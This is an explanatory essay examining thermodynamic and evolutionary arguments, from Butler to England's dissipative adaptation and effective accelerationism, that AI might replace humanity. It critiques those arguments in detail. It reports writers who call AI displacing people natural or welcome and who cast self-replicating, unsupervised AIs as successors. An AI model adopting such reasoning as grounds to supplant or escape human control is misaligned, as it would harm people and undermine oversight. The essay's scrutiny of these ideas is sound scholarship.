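# Thermodynamic and evolutionary arguments that AI may replace humanity

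## The claim that AI may replace humanity, and the physics and biology it uses

Several writers argue that artificial intelligence could take over from human beings as the dominant form of life, or of something like life, on Earth. They hold that this would follow from general laws rather than from anyone's decision. Their arguments draw on two sciences. From thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, comes the idea that technology grows because it uses up energy, much as living things do. From evolutionary biology comes the idea that whatever leaves the most copies becomes common, whether it consists of cells or of software. The arguments differ a good deal in detail, but most of them need the same three steps:

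1. Technology spreads and evolves. People copy the designs that work, alter them and copy them again.
2. AI, unlike a plough or an engine, might one day maintain and copy itself without people.
3. Selection would then favour AI over people, who would lose resources, control and perhaps their existence.

Each of these steps can be true while the next is false. Ploughs have changed over thousands of years because farmers and smiths kept the designs that worked, but ploughs can't make other ploughs. Machines that could keep going without people also wouldn't necessarily outcompete them. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, describe a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon, launch it into orbit for building a space station and use it to make more mining machines. According to the study, 100 metric tons of starting material would be enough. Such a colony might keep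 going with no people nearby, but it wouldn't compete with anyone for land or power on Earth.

Copying alone is not enough for selection, which also needs differences between the copies. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that some computer viruses spread more than others, but most don't produce new variants when they copy themselves. Even if AIs do copy themselves and vary, the third step also requires that the traits that help an AI spread are traits that hurt people. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that reproduced without supervision and competed freely would pose a grave danger, but they deny that the minimal conditions for evolution are enough to produce such AIs.

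### Two early versions of the argument

The idea had appeared in print by June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. That month, *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom alongside the plants and animals, with the lever as their common ancestor. He suggested that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also argued that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants.

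Butler expected machines to become supreme, with people standing to them as horses and dogs stand to us, and he thought this might be quite comfortable. He wrote that it was reasonable to suppose "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people for feeding, repair and above all reproduction, which would always remain in human hands. But he also allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since people had an interest in giving them some. His reason for expecting kindness would then no longer hold. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, which may not be entirely serious. The economists Lo and Zhao (2026) use Butler's remark about kindness as the epigraph to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, where they argue that dependence favours kindness only when people direct their help towards the AIs that benefit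 them.

Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Belin took the argument much further in an essay published in book form in 1991. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that could reproduce and evolve beyond their original design. The closest example they could find at the time was the computer virus, which copies itself, stores a description of itself and uses its host computer's electricity much as a biological virus uses a cell. But these viruses evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them, and random changes to their code almost always broke them.

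Farmer and Belin observed that cars also "evolve" in a sense, as people edit the blueprints that serve as a car's genome. A tool that edits its own blueprint would be new. Change could then be very fast, because a designer, human or artificial, can pass on an improvement directly instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

They thought economic incentives made artificial life practically unavoidable, and they were particularly frightened by its military uses. Once self-reproducing war machines existed, people might be unable to dismantle them even if they agreed to. They were more tentative about competition with humans, writing only that it might arise, and that our successors might turn out cold and malevolent or might far surpass us in wisdom. They also regarded the replacement of one species by another as the natural order of evolution, and hinted that resisting it would be narrow-minded.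 This is a value judgement that does not follow from any prediction about machines.

### Entropy and free energy

If a phone is left switched on in a drawer, its battery runs down over a day or two. The energy that was concentrated in the battery ends up slightly warming the phone, the drawer and the air in the room. All of that energy still exists, but it is spread over so many molecules that it can no longer light the screen. *The Second Law*, a set of university chemistry notes, defines entropy as how dispersed a system's energy is. According to the second law of thermodynamics, any process that happens by itself raises the total entropy of the system and its surroundings. This is why the warmth in the room never recharges the battery by itself.

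The law applies to total entropy, so the entropy of one part can fall or stay low as long as entropy elsewhere rises by at least as much. When the phone is plugged in, it is an open system in the sense relevant here, because usable energy flows in and waste heat flows out. The battery stays charged as long as this flow continues, and the power station produces more than enough entropy to offset the order in the battery.

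Living things work in the same way. In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger observed that an organism keeps moving and exchanging material with its environment for much longer than we would expect of lifeless matter. An isolated lifeless system usually comes to a standstill very soon. That standstill is equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy, and for an organism it means death. Schrödinger wrote that an organism delays it by feeding "upon negative entropy". An animal does this by eating and a plant by absorbing sunlight, and neither can stay away from equilibrium for long after the supply stops. The same would be true of a data centre, however intelligent its software.

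To apply the second law directly, one has to add up entropy changes in the surroundings as well as in the system, which is a nuisance. Free energy, as LibreTexts' *Putting the Second Law to Work* explains, gives a test that looks only at the system. Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At constant temperature and volume it is

F = U − TS,

where U is the system's internal energy, T its absolute temperature and S its entropy. The connection with the second law takes a few lines. The phone in the drawer does practically no work on anything outside it, so when its energy changes by ΔU (a negative number, since it is losing energy), the room receives the heat −ΔU and gains entropy −ΔU/T. Adding the phone's own entropy change, ΔS, gives a total of ΔS − ΔU/T, which equals −ΔF/T. Total entropy therefore rises exactly when the phone's free energy falls. The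 battery runs down until F is as low as it can go, and the size of the drop is also the most work that the battery could have done on the way.

Variational free energy is often confused with thermodynamic free energy, but it is a statistical measure of how badly a system's internal model fits its observations, not a quantity of energy. For any observation, it equals the "surprise" (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that observation) plus a penalty for error in the system's estimate of the hidden causes, so it is never smaller than the surprise.

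Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, traces the shared name to the machine-learning researcher Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators, who noticed that a quantity they wanted to optimise had the same mathematical form as the physicist's free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston then built a general theory of brains and organisms on it, the free energy principle. Kenny complains that Friston's early writings frequently conflate the two quantities. Friston and his co-authors later distinguished them in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), stating that variational free energy is not the kind found in statistical mechanics. The entropy in their formula is that of the system's estimate of the outside world, not that of the system's own internal states. Minimising variational free energy raises the first entropy and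 usually lowers the second.

### Three things "technology minimises free energy" could mean

Under these definitions, the claim that technology, life or intelligence "minimises free energy" can mean at least three things, each with different implications.

It could mean that technology relaxes towards equilibrium, as any machine does when people unplug it and leave it alone. But a machine at its minimum of thermodynamic free energy could no longer run, like a phone with a flat battery, so this reading doesn't support the expectation that machines will flourish.

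It could mean that technology uses up available energy. An engine, a city or a data centre takes in fuel or electricity and turns it into waste heat, which physicists call dissipation. The fuel's free energy falls, while the machine itself stays far from equilibrium. This description is accurate but explains little, since a bonfire also dissipates the energy in its fuel and builds nothing. The second law alone does not explain how dissipation leads to growing complexity. That requires an extra principle, such as the physicist Jeremy England's proposal of dissipative adaptation, in which matter driven by an outside source of energy tends towards states whose histories absorbed and dissipated more work. Farmer and Belin, who believed that nature tends to organise itself, conceded that physics had a precise law of increasing disorder but no good general theory of self-organisation.

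It could also mean that technology reduces prediction error, in the statistical sense of variational free energy. This reading seems to fit AI best, since training a language model consists largely of reducing its prediction error. But a model can predict better while the computer running it uses either more or less electricity, so this reading implies nothing about energy use. Friston's principle is also extremely broad. In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) call it "influential and controversial" and summarise it as covering any self-organising system that can be separated statistically from its environment and that keeps itself in a steady state away from equilibrium. If that is right, the principle applies equally to people and machines, so it cannot by itself show which of them will displace the other.

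An argument that starts with one of these meanings and ends with another does not support its conclusion. The fact that data centres dissipate a great deal of energy does not imply that they are heading towards some optimum, and certainly not that the second law of thermodynamics requires them to spread.

### What natural selection requires

The biological arguments have a firmer starting point, because biologists have stated fairly exactly when evolution by natural selection happens. In the best-known statement, *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: members of a population differ (variation), those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect, so successful parents tend to have successful descendants (heredity).

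The list contains no reference to genes, or even to life. Lewontin stressed that inheritance could be cultural and that competition for scarce resources is not essential. For example, if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes the more common.

He also described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and then added a strand to copy. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants took over. When the researchers added a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present. These strands evolved while depending completely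 on an enzyme and ingredients that people supplied, which shows that something can undergo natural selection while being far from self-sufficient.

A product line passes the same test, at least loosely. Phones vary in size, price and battery life. Manufacturers make more of the models that sell better and base more successors on them. Next year's model inherits most of its design from this year's. But buyers and engineers do the selecting, engineers introduce most of the variation on purpose, and factories do the reproducing. Over time phones come to suit the people who buy them, or at least the people who sell them, which is Butler's point about usefulness again. If Lewontin's conditions hold, a population can evolve, but one has to look at its environment to find out in which direction.

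Meeting these conditions also doesn't guarantee that a population will change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes how a population can meet them and stay the same because selection keeps several variants in balance. A population can also evolve without meeting a strict reading of the conditions, for instance when two variants leave the same number of offspring on average but one reproduces twice as fast. This example is relevant to software, which can go through many generations while a human family goes through one.

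These arguments repeatedly use the term "replicator", which the biologist Richard Dawkins defined as anything of which copies are made. For a phone, the replicator is the design, since factories don't build phones by copying other phones. For an AI model, the most obvious replicator is the file of weights, the numbers set by training, which a computer can copy exactly in minutes. Dawkins called a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied. Weights already do this, because they determine how a model behaves, and people keep and copy the models whose behaviour they like.

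Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants. It is different from strength, intelligence or merit. For example, an intelligent model that nobody runs has a fitness of zero. Writers on AI often measure fitness by the computing resources a system's successors receive.

A lineage is a line of descent, which in AI means systems that inherit weights, design or training recipe from one another. Farmer and Belin noted that the ability to evolve belongs to lineages rather than to individuals. AI lineages can be hard to separate because, as Boudry and Friederich observe, developers share improvements freely across them, and a new system may draw as much on a competitor's idea as on its own predecessor. Members of one AI lineage can also be more closely tied together than animal relatives are. Lo and Zhao point out that they may share infrastructure as well as weights, so a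 single fault can stop thousands of them at once, and for now they rely largely on people to restart them.

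## Jeremy England's physics of self-replication and its use by effective accelerationists

Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to explain why matter would organise itself into living things, which the second law leaves unexplained. In 2013 he derived the minimum entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself. He and two colleagues then gave a mathematical argument for dissipative adaptation, the idea that, other things being equal, matter is more likely to end up in a state if it dissipated more energy on the way there.

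Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement whose members want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. Early proponents took England's work as physical grounds for believing that the universe favours ever more intelligent civilisations, human or not. Whether the physics supports this belief depends on the details of England's short derivation.

### The Crooks relation

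When someone slides a coin across a table, friction stops the coin and warms the table slightly. The laws of mechanics don't forbid the reverse, in which the table's molecules all happen to push the same way and send the coin back. It is just absurdly unlikely. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published a relation that gives the odds:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT).

Here P(forward) is the probability that a system goes through a particular sequence of states from a given starting point. P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces the sequence if it starts from the end with all velocities reversed. Q is the heat released into the surroundings during the forward sequence, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the thermal energy of one molecule.

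If a molecule changes shape and releases 3kT of heat, the change is about 20 times as likely as its exact reverse. A five-gram coin sliding at half a metre per second releases about 10¹⁷ kT as friction stops it, so nobody will ever see it slide back.

Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, explain the relation by counting the possible arrangements of the surrounding molecules. The laws of motion work equally well backwards, so a sequence of events and its reverse correspond to equally many arrangements. But the surroundings have more possible arrangements after receiving heat than before, so the arrangements that would produce the reverse sequence are a smaller share of the total. The surroundings must start in thermal equilibrium for this reasoning to hold, but the system itself can be any distance from equilibrium, so the relation can apply to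 living things.

### The least entropy that a replicator must produce

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the relation to large groups of arrangements. Let I stand for every arrangement of a flask's contents in which a microbiologist would count one healthy bacterium, and II for every arrangement with two. Averaging the Crooks relation over all the paths from I to II gives

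P(II→I) / P(I→II) = ⟨e^(−ΔS)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average and ΔS is the total entropy produced along a path, in units of k. It consists of the heat released, divided by kT, plus any change in the entropy of the flask's contents. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so

⟨ΔS⟩ ≥ ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)].

If both directions are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero and the result is the ordinary second law. The more strongly a process runs in one direction, the more entropy it has to produce.

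Now suppose that each replicator copies itself at a rate g, and that a new copy falls back into its raw materials at a rate δ. In a short time dt these events have probabilities g dt and δ dt. The dt cancels, which leaves

ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ).

For example, a replicator whose copying rate is a thousand times its decay rate must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy per copy. Rearranging the formula gives an upper limit on the growth rate g, which is g ≤ δe^ΔS. For a given decay rate δ, a replicator that dissipates more heat has a higher maximum growth rate. A less durable replicator also has a higher limit, because a larger δ reduces the entropy it must produce to reach the same growth rate.

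England illustrated this with a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in number every hour. RNA's links last about four years in water, and from these figures he calculated that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The actual reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so copying it in the same way and at the same speed would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole. The reaction can't provide that much, so the less durable RNA has the advantage in this comparison.

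He also applied the calculation to *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes. For this he needed the probability that one of two bacteria would turn back into the food from which it grew. Nobody has seen this happen, so he set an upper limit on the probability using an event he considered more likely, in which water breaks all 1.6 billion peptide bonds that hold the cell's proteins together. A single bond lasts about 600 years. England concluded that a dividing bacterium must produce at least 6.7 × 10¹⁰ units of entropy, or about 42 per peptide bond. It releases heat equivalent to about 220 units per bond, which is less than six times the minimum.

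England's 2012 preprint used a simpler model of how a cell falls apart and put the heat released at less than three times the minimum. The figure therefore depends heavily on how one models an event that no one can observe. England also acknowledged that the bound would allow *E. coli* to grow much faster while releasing the same heat. He thought the speed of its slowest chemical reactions probably limited its growth much more than the bound did.

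### An objection to the bound on growth and decay

England's general inequality is well supported. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), a mathematical note on his paper, rederives it using deterministic rather than random dynamics. Kolchinsky (2024) disputes its application to growth and decay rates. He argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that no replicator can both copy itself and revert to its raw materials at constant per-capita rates.

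His reasoning starts from the fact that an existing replicator has to help build each new one. In the exact reverse of this process, one replicator helps to take another apart. In the simplest case, this happens at a rate proportional to the square of the population, because twice as many replicators have four times as many encounters. A constant decay rate per head would make it proportional to the population itself. When Kolchinsky extended England's bound to a population of n replicators with both rates constant, it became

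σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n,

where σ is the entropy produced in building one replicator. Since n can be as large as one likes, no finite amount of entropy would be enough.

Real organisms avoid this contradiction because they die by breaking down into other substances, not by turning back into food. This happens through separate reactions, whose speed has no fixed relation to how much entropy copying produces. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation. If this is used as the decay rate, the minimum is only 7.6 units of entropy per division, less than a cell produces by splitting a single molecule of its fuel, ATP. The bacterium actually produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ units, more than 40 billion times the minimum, so the minimum is no real constraint.

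The RNA example has a similar problem. England assumed that RNA reverts to its raw materials more slowly than water breaks it down. Kolchinsky points out that with enough pyrophosphate (a by-product of the copying), RNA can revert in about a minute per link, while breakdown by water takes four years.

England's *E. coli* estimate relies on the general inequality, so it may still be a fair estimate of how much dissipation is needed to make a process practically irreversible. But it does not connect that dissipation to how fast bacteria multiply or die in practice, so it does not support the idea that whatever dissipates more will reproduce more.

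For software, the thermodynamic minimum matters even less. England notes that his inequality is closely related to Landauer's bound, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit of information. At room temperature, erasing a terabyte must release at least about 20 billionths of a joule, while a laptop uses tens of joules every second. How quickly an AI model spreads depends instead on who has the hardware and wants to run it.

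### Dissipative adaptation and its four terms

Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took up a broader question. Suppose that a system starts in some condition and could later be in either of two others, A or B. Which is more likely? The surroundings have a fixed temperature, and an outside influence, such as sunlight or regular shaking, does work on the system. They applied the averaged Crooks relation to both outcomes and divided one result by the other. In simplified notation, this gives

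ln(P_A / P_B) = −ΔD + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. The four quantities are:

- D, the distance from thermal equilibrium. The minus sign means that the outcome closer to equilibrium is more likely. This is the familiar tendency of things to cool down, mix and fall apart.
- R, the logarithm of the probability that the system would go back to its starting point. Oddly, the outcome that is easier to reverse is more likely. The reason is that a low barrier speeds up travel in both directions, so a place that is easy to leave is generally also easy to reach.
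- Ψ, the average work that the system absorbs and dissipates on the way to the outcome, in units of kT. More is better, and this is the basis of dissipative adaptation.
- Φ, a penalty for inconsistency. To a first approximation, it is half the variance of the dissipated work across the different paths to the outcome. An outcome that the system reaches with reliably high dissipation is more likely than one where the amount varies wildly.

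The paper's 2014 preprint has a slightly different version, which uses internal entropy instead of distance from equilibrium and dissipated heat instead of dissipated work.

"More dissipation is favoured" is true only if the other three quantities are equal. If reaching A dissipates 10kT more than reaching B, that alone would make A about 22,000 times as likely as B. But if A lies behind barriers that lower R by 15, the exponent becomes −5 and B is about 150 times as likely as A. An intricate structure will often be in A's position, since it may be far from equilibrium and take many steps to build.

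Dissipation can also make no difference. According to the preprint, a driven system may cycle through the same states, absorbing work and releasing heat. In that case, Φ rises by the same amount as Ψ and the two cancel.

The preprint also gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A particle sits in the middle of three hollows in a row, with equal barriers between them. If nothing disturbs the hollows, it is equally likely to hop left or right. Suppose an outside force makes the left hollow and the barrier next to it rise and fall together. A particle in the left hollow always faces the same climb to get out, so returning to the middle is as easy from the left as from the right. But from the middle, the left barrier is sometimes low, and the particle usually jumps at those moments.

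If the barriers are normally 10kT high and the left one drops to 5kT at its lowest, a hop to the left is then about 150 times as likely as a hop to the right. At that moment the left hollow is also 5kT below the middle, so the particle releases 5kT of heat if it hops left and none if it hops right. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the bias to the left matches the extra heat released. However, the physicists had to choose the set-up carefully so that returning was equally easy from both sides.

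### Tests by England's group and other physicists

England's group also looked for dissipative adaptation in a richer simulation. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, randomly jostled particles react with one another while a force pushes on them at a regular frequency. The particles came to form structures that resonated with this frequency, much as a swing moves further if someone pushes it in time. Absorbing more work was key to keeping these structures stable. The simulation shows that dissipative adaptation can occur in a toy chemistry driven at a steady frequency. That is far from showing that it explains the origin of life, let alone the future of civilisation.

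Predicting an outcome requires all four quantities, and two of them are very hard to obtain. R is the probability of a reversal that may never happen in the lifetime of the universe. Φ involves an average of exponentials, which extremely rare paths can dominate. Marsland and England regard this as a general limit on predictions far from equilibrium. The preprint partly deals with it by averaging only over likely paths, but one still needs to know how likely the system is to retrace them. According to the preprint itself, one might as well run a detailed simulation and see what happens.

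The physicists Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, found several cases in which living processes don't work better when they dissipate more. One was kinesin, a protein that uses ATP to carry cargo inside cells. In their model, kinesin was most efficient at an ATP concentration of about 3.5 millimolar. Raising the concentration further, up to 10 millimolar, increased dissipation and made it less efficient. They also simulated a chemical clock, which was most regular at an intermediate level of dissipation. These results don't contradict the four-term formula, which describes how likely a state is, not how well it functions. But they do undermine the looser idea that more dissipation makes living things work better.

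De Gioia (2026), in *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production*, examined whether natural selection increases dissipation, a question closer to the claims of e/acc. The paper models strains of microbes competing for one nutrient in a tank with a constant inflow. As long as evolution was much slower than the changes in nutrient level and population, selection raised the rate at which the microbes' metabolism produced entropy. The rise was proportional to the variance in how quickly the strains took up the nutrient.

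The increase had a limit, however, because microbes can't consume more than flows into the tank. Trade-offs between traits lowered that limit further. When evolution was about as fast as the ecological changes, the steady pattern could break down. The model also assumes that every strain produces the same entropy per gram of nutrient. These results show that selection can increase dissipation in some circumstances, but not that it does so in general.

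### How e/acc gets from physics to the "will of the universe"

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, give the best-known statement of the movement's physical argument. The two writers use pseudonyms, and their text is a list of brief points that they put together quickly. The main steps are:

1. Life emerged through dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
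3. Replication and evolution are special cases of this, because more copies use up free energy faster.
4. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. Companies, states and capitalism as a whole carry it on at a larger scale.
5. People should accelerate this process, and so follow the "will of the universe".
6. Intelligence has no need to stay biological. To spread to the stars, it will have to move to other materials.

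The word "exponentially" has a basis in the physics. The formula gives the logarithm of the odds, so every extra kT of average dissipation multiplies the odds by about 2.7 if nothing else changes. But a one-unit change in any of the other three quantities has an equally large effect. The *Notes* leave those quantities out, and so present a tendency that holds when they are equal as a tendency of the universe.

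The first step also goes further than the physicists did. The preprint argues that a driven system should adapt even if nothing in it reproduces, but calls it "quite a mystery" how the system would come to absorb energy better without reproduction and selection. The abstract of the 2016 paper mentions only a "possible analogy" with the way evolutionary adaptations emerge. The third step has some basis, since the paper includes two types of competing replicators as an example. But an example that fits the formula doesn't show that evolution generally favors whatever uses up the most free energy, and Kolchinsky's calculation shows that growth and dissipation can be only loosely connected.

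The formula has no term for intelligence. Intelligent beings are good at finding energy, but that is an observation about them and doesn't follow from the Crooks relation. England even suggests an advantage for the opposite kind of design in his 2013 paper, where he writes that one strategy for replicators competing to dominate a population is to be simpler and more prone to fall apart.

Jezos and bayeslord also use evolutionary theory to argue against regulation. They cite Fisher's fundamental theorem, according to which average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that societies should preserve variety and let markets find the best uses of a new technology. There are reasonable arguments for experimentation, but fitness in the theorem is only the rate of leaving descendants. A market with varied AI systems might become better at producing whatever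 gets copied most, whether that is useful medical software or an app that people can't stop using.

Their claim about "zombie" successors, meaning highly intelligent systems without consciousness, matters more for the question of replacement. They say we needn't worry about such systems because they would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. None of the four quantities measures consciousness. To defend the claim, they would have to show that consciousness helps a system obtain resources and that no unconscious system could do the same things equally well, which the *Notes* don't attempt.

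### A tree, the Earth and the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines whether the theory can predict the spread of life. Its author thinks England's derivation is correct but doubts that it supports such broad claims. The essay works through three cases of increasing size.

One thought experiment encloses a tree and the soil around its roots in an imaginary barrier that lets radiation through but not matter. This system fits the assumptions of England's theory well, since sunlight does work on it and waste heat flows out. If dissipation decided the outcome, the tree should be favoured over bare soil. But the sunlight turns into heat in either case, although with the tree some of it passes through leaves and sugar first. Bare soil is also closer to equilibrium and takes fewer steps to reach from a seed, and in the long run the tree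 dies and rots.

The same applies to the Earth. Sunlight warms the planet and the heat goes back into space, whether or not anything is alive there. Life does change the total heat given off, since a dark forest absorbs light that pale sand would reflect, so the essay goes slightly too far in treating its effect as irrelevant. But the effect is small compared with the differences between planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total solar energy, and it has no life. Whether a planet could support life depends on its chemistry, which the formula includes only within its terms for equilibrium and reversal. One would still have to study that chemistry in the ordinary way.

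Dissipative adaptation doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, and this is the most damaging case for e/acc. The theory requires an outside source of work, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe is doing work on it. The universe can only use up the free energy it already has. A supporter of e/acc could answer that the relevant systems are smaller, such as planets near stars, and according to the essay, most parts of the universe probably do qualify. But then the tendency belongs to particular places under particular conditions, as with the tree and the Earth, and there is no overall direction to follow.

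Even if the universe favoured maximum entropy, it wouldn't follow that it favoured civilisation, because black holes hold far more entropy than stars, planets and living things. According to the essay's calculation, dropping nutrients into any realistic stellar black hole produces more entropy than bacteria could by feeding on the same nutrients. The goal of maximising entropy would therefore give people little reason to build data centres.

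### Whether people should welcome being replaced

Even if all these objections to the prediction fail, and physics does make it likely that machines will displace people, it wouldn't follow that this would be good or that anyone should help it happen. Philosophers trace this point to David Hume, who noted that writers tend to move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

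The LessWrong essay gives the example of infant death, which was common throughout history and entirely natural, and which people rightly tried to prevent. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor's account of the nitrogen cycle were accurate, it would be no reason to let her die.

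It is also odd to urge people to obey a law of physics. As the essay points out, someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If replacement were inevitable in that sense, campaigning for it would be pointless. A supporter could say that physics makes the outcome likely and that human effort affects how soon it comes. That position is coherent, but it means that people have a choice, and they need some reason other than physics to choose replacement.

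Those who would welcome AI successors have such reasons, and their case is stronger without the thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord argue that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe has little reason to insist that it take human form. They expect later generations to see that insistence much as we see the belief that the Earth is at the centre of everything. They add that humans would never have existed if earlier species could have stopped new ones from branching off. And since most free energy lies beyond the solar system, they think that minds confined to biological bodies would miss nearly all of it.

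Daniel Faggella, who writes about the long-term future of AI, thinks people should aim to hand the future over only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that they would be glad to do so. This position avoids the is-ought problem because it starts from a judgement about what is valuable instead of treating whatever wins as good. It also rules out many possible successors, including any system that spread because it was good at acquiring computing power but felt nothing and cared about nothing, however much energy it used.

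The argument about the human form is persuasive up to a point. If an AI could think, enjoy things and care about others, its running on silicon would be a poor reason to disregard it. But this is a reason to treat such an AI well, and perhaps to create more like it, not to get rid of existing people, who have lives and plans of their own and mostly want their children to have a future. The argument from earlier species has a similar gap, since we can be glad that our ancestors evolved without thinking that every species they displaced had a duty to make way for them. Even the argument about distant energy supports sending machines to the stars more than it supports replacing anyone on Earth.

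## Technology explained as a way of using up energy

Effective accelerationists make claims about the whole universe, but several scientists have made a narrower claim, that technology spreads because it speeds up the conversion of usable energy into waste heat. On this view, cooking, travelling and computing are ways of burning fuel, although people believe they burn fuel in order to do these things. The essay *Towards a Pragmatist Thermodynamics of Technosphere Evolution* (2025) illustrates this reversal of means and ends with a phrase it credits to Lineweaver, "Food Has Produced Us to Eat It."

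Sawada and Toma (2026), in *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life*, distinguish the entropy that a body produces internally from "external entropy production", which comes from fires, vehicles and factories. By their account, our ancestors' brains passed a critical size of about 480 cubic centimetres around 2.5 million years ago, and people began to cooperate in making tools and controlling fire. They conclude that entropy production is "the goal of nature" in systems far from equilibrium and that technology, from stone tools to AI, is only its medium.

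Their mathematical model is simple. N is brain size, S is the size of a cooperating group and P is external entropy production per person:

dN/dt = CNS − γN,  dS/dt = BN − μS,  P = AS.

The other letters are constants. Bigger groups make brains grow, bigger brains make groups grow, and bigger groups burn more. But P does not appear in the first two equations, so entropy production has no effect on brains or groups. Brains would grow exactly as before if A were zero and nobody ever lit a fire. The model therefore treats entropy production as a by-product, a view the paper rejects. The model can also describe only the very beginning of the process, because at the estimated growth rate of 20 per million years, an extra 10 cubic centimetres of brain would become about 5,000 cubic metres after a million years.

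Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, apply similar reasoning to AI policy. They hold that open systems naturally evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy, and that halting the growth of AI would therefore contradict the nature of life. They are also worried about heat. If E_base is the rate at which civilisation dissipates energy now, E_opt the saving from better management by AI and E_AI the power that the AI uses, the new total is

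E_total = E_base − E_opt + E_AI.

At first, AI could save much more energy than it uses. Zhu and Zhu give the example of cargo ships, for which a little computing could find routes that save a great deal of fuel. If AI then expanded without limit, it could use up the savings and overheat the planet. Zhu and Zhu describe four possible futures: people do without AI and energy use climbs to the Earth's limit, people reinvest the savings in more AI, people keep much of the savings, or people push energy use as close to the limit as they can. Keeping much of the savings is possible only if societies can choose to dissipate less energy than they might, which they couldn't do if physical law required open systems to maximise dissipation.

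### The maximum entropy production hypothesis

Besides the second law, the arguments in both papers require something like the maximum entropy production hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, when a system far from equilibrium could behave in several ways, it settles into the one that produces entropy fastest within its constraints.

The best-known success of this idea is in climate science. The tropics receive more sunlight than the poles, and winds and ocean currents carry heat between them. Suppose that the temperature gap would be D with no heat flow, and that each unit of flow F narrows it by an amount a. Entropy production is then roughly proportional to

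F(D − aF).

This is zero if no heat flows or if so much flows that the gap disappears. It peaks at F = D/2a, where the flow has halved the gap. In the 1970s the climate scientist Garth Paltridge found that a calculation of this type gave temperatures close to the real ones. But the 2021 review *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* reports that the hypothesis works well for horizontal heat transport and apparently fails for vertical transport, which produces most of the entropy.

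Attempts to derive the hypothesis from more basic physics have had trouble. Sawada and Toma rely on the relation that England used, in which a process that produces σ units of entropy is e^σ times as likely as its reverse. They say this amounts to maximum entropy production when several events are possible, but it doesn't, because the relation compares a process with its own reverse rather than with the alternatives. For example, a system could have about a 90 percent chance of producing 10 units of entropy and about a 10 percent chance of producing 20. The relation holds if the reverse processes have chances of about 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 5 billion, yet the less dissipative process is about nine times as likely as the other.

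A more elaborate derivation from information theory influenced many ecologists and atmospheric scientists. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) argues that the derivation is fundamentally flawed, and mentions a claim that the proper assumption would predict *minimum* entropy production. There is also no single hypothesis to test. In *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles*, Bruers distinguishes at least six, some about maxima and some about minima, each with its own range of validity. *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014) offers a counterexample to the maximum version.

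Supporters concede much of this. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, write that the field remains heavily debated and that physicists don't generally accept the idea. They blame conflicting formulations and a shortage of precise experiments, so they ran experiments of their own. They put silver particles in small vials of alcohol and applied a high voltage. The particles lined up into chains that conducted electricity between two electrodes 6 millimetres apart. They then connected two vials side by side to the same supply, through a resistor that limited the current. Usually only one vial formed a lasting chain. As soon as it did, the voltage across both vials dropped too low for the other to build its own. At much higher voltages, both could keep a chain going.

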